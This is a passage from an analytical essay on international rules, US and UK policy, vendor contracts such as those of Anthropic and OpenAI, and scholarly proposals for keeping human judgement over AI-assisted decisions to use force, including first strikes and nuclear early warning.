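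In November 2026, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said his country was leading an initiative to ensure that AI never decides on the use of weapons of mass destruction, according to La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). On 4 December, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They listed "early warning systems" among the areas where AI could increase the danger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). That wording addresses threat assessment more directly than resolution 80/23 does. The call does not legally bind the nine nuclear-armed states, which have not joined the treaty and boycotted the conference.

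### Weaker rules for conventional force

No comparable promise covers a conventional first strike like State A's. The UN General Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), that international law, including the UN Charter, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. This is broad enough to include software that only gives advice. But the resolution doesn't change State A's position, because A was already subject to the Charter's limits on force and can still decide for itself how much a human contributes.

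A follow-up resolution, 80/58, set up talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting devoted to military AI in general. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants discussed decision-support systems, mainly those that recommend actions to commanders during a war. They considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, but agreed on none. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the United States did not attend.

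American policy had changed by then. The United States backed the 2024 resolution but voted against its successor, saying it risked creating "a global governance regime" for a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. When the subject returned to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control, while the United States said the UN was the wrong forum, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

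The United States had earlier promoted an alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It is not legally binding, but it covers AI that advises leaders, since the State Department's definition of military AI includes decision-support systems for defence leaders "at all levels". States that endorse it agree to test their systems rigorously, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and train personnel to understand a system's limits and to reduce automation bias. If A had followed these measures, its leader would have been better placed to question the 90 per cent figure. But the declaration does not require a human to decide whether to start a war. An early version included the promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version left it out.

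The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive binds Pentagon staff, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The Pentagon can also amend the directive, though it must notify Congress of any change.

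The directive does not require a human to approve each attack, although people often describe it that way. "Appropriate" judgement can mean the judgement a commander exercises when deciding to deploy the weapon. The directive also covers only weapons, so it would not apply to a system that only warned the President to expect an attack. It also excludes cyber capabilities, where Deeks and colleagues expect automated self-defence to develop first.

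A treaty under discussion would have the same limitation. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in November 2026 to work towards an accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) describes a draft text under which humans must retain responsibility throughout a weapon's life. Even a strong treaty on these lines would regulate weapons that choose targets, not forecasts that persuade a leader to start a war.

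### Pressure on human control in 2026

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, published a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. In it he treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned systems. One of its leading projects was a network of AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. He also told officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

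That clause led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using on classified networks. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon answered that it would obey the law and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations it could carry out. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

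Anthropic's two limits would not have affected a system like State A's. The company supported the use of Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning, all of which are involved in a threat assessment. The Washington Post reported on a related disagreement, in which a Pentagon official asked whether the military could use Claude to help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The Pentagon said Amodei had replied that officials could call the company to work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence.

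OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Under the wording it published, the military may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Similar wording covers other high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval. The contract therefore requires a human decision only where some other rule already does. Almost no such rule covers advice on starting a war, apart from the law on who may give the order.

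A company's terms would be a poor substitute for legislation. They can restrict only the company's own model, so a government can buy another one, and voters have no say in what a company permits. The Pentagon's objection has some force for these reasons, but it would be stronger if Congress had decided which uses of AI in decisions about war are lawful.

British officials have faced similar pressure. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that they were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". This is a serious argument about drones that jamming has cut off from their operators, but it has little bearing on a decision to strike first, which is rarely so hurried.

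Five months later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham seemed to take the opposite position. In 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he calls on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. Its four proposed guardrails are that people can detect when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves good purposes and is kept from those who would misuse it.

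Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction, and the guardrails do not mention war. Britain could therefore sign the compact and still relax its rules on targeting. Governments could apply the same ideas to threat assessment, where independent checks and prompt reports of failures would be valuable, but they would have to state that explicitly. Agreement also looks difficult. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his appeal with Trump's statement that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

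### Making authorisation more than a signature

Researchers on Erskine's project wrote detailed recommendations for Australia's Department of Defence on the decision to go to war itself, and Erskine submitted a shorter version to the UN Secretary-General. The recommendations are not binding, and most would need money, staff or a change in the law to carry out.

The sociologist Jenny Davis would ban automating decisions to resort to force. For decisions that use AI advice, she wants "experts-in-the-loop", with senior officers and intelligence specialists as core decision-makers instead of leaving the system to technicians. An expert on State B might have known that B calls up reservists every year. Davis would also give these experts basic technical training, which may be risky if, as Horowitz and Kahn concluded, a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The training would probably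 need to include practice at catching a system's mistakes.

Yee-Kuang Heng proposes a "challenge function", in which staff routinely question AI-assisted intelligence in normal times so that the habit exists before a crisis. This is probably the most useful of the recommendations, because analysts who might hesitate to contradict the system would have the job of doing so. Like integrators, the challengers would need direct access to the leader.

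Sienknecht recommends an oversight body of specialists in technology, law and ethics, along with developers, decision-makers and members of civil society, to advise military and political leaders on decisions about force. Such a body could be valuable when a government is choosing and testing a system. During a crisis, however, secrecy might exclude many of its members, and a leader could ignore its advice. Assaad and Williams suggest an independent regulator, drawing on how governments control hazards such as nuclear power, to make sure that experts assess the risks properly and that the military acts on their findings. A regulator that could forbid the use of an untested forecasting system would be harder to ignore than an advisory panel.

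More procedure can also weaken deterrence. Osonde Osoba, another contributor, describes a scenario in which safeguards slow a state's decisions so much that its threats to respond lose credibility. This is a good reason to settle in advance the procedure for responding to an actual attack, but a weak objection to careful review of a first strike.

Erskine's recommendations address leaders' attitudes. She wants governments to state explicitly that responsibility stays with political and military leaders and with legislatures, and to teach leaders how the software works. She also recommends designing systems that do not seem human and that remind users of the systems' limits. Finally, she proposes "supplementary responsibilities of restraint", new international norms on whether, when and how to use AI in judgements about starting a war. These steps are cheap and consistent with existing law,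 but reminders may not achieve much by themselves. Participants in a study by Holbrook and colleagues usually deferred to a robot even though it had warned them it was fallible.

Measures that change what people can do seem more promising. Erskine and Davis warn against cutting the time for checking predictions, because a government that did so would build automation bias into its procedures. Renic suggests using virtual reality exercises to vary the speed of a simulated decision and find the point at which people can no longer reason about it or intervene. Governments could use the results to set a minimum time for review. Deeks wants contracts that give the military information about a system's data, training and limits, which would help a leader more than a list of permitted uses. She also recommends openness about reviews of past AI errors.

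The recommendations are vaguest about legislatures. Bianca Baggiarini argues that democratic legitimacy requires governments to make the technology transparent and also to be open about the politics of the decision, but the openness about politics is required only "to the extent possible". The War Powers Resolution already requires the President to report the circumstances that made force necessary and to estimate its scope and duration. Congress could also require a classified annex listing any AI forecasts the President received, including those that pointed against a strike, and naming the officials who had checked them. The annex would arrive too late to prevent a mistaken attack, but a president who knew in advance that it was due would have a reason to ask how the forecasts were produced.
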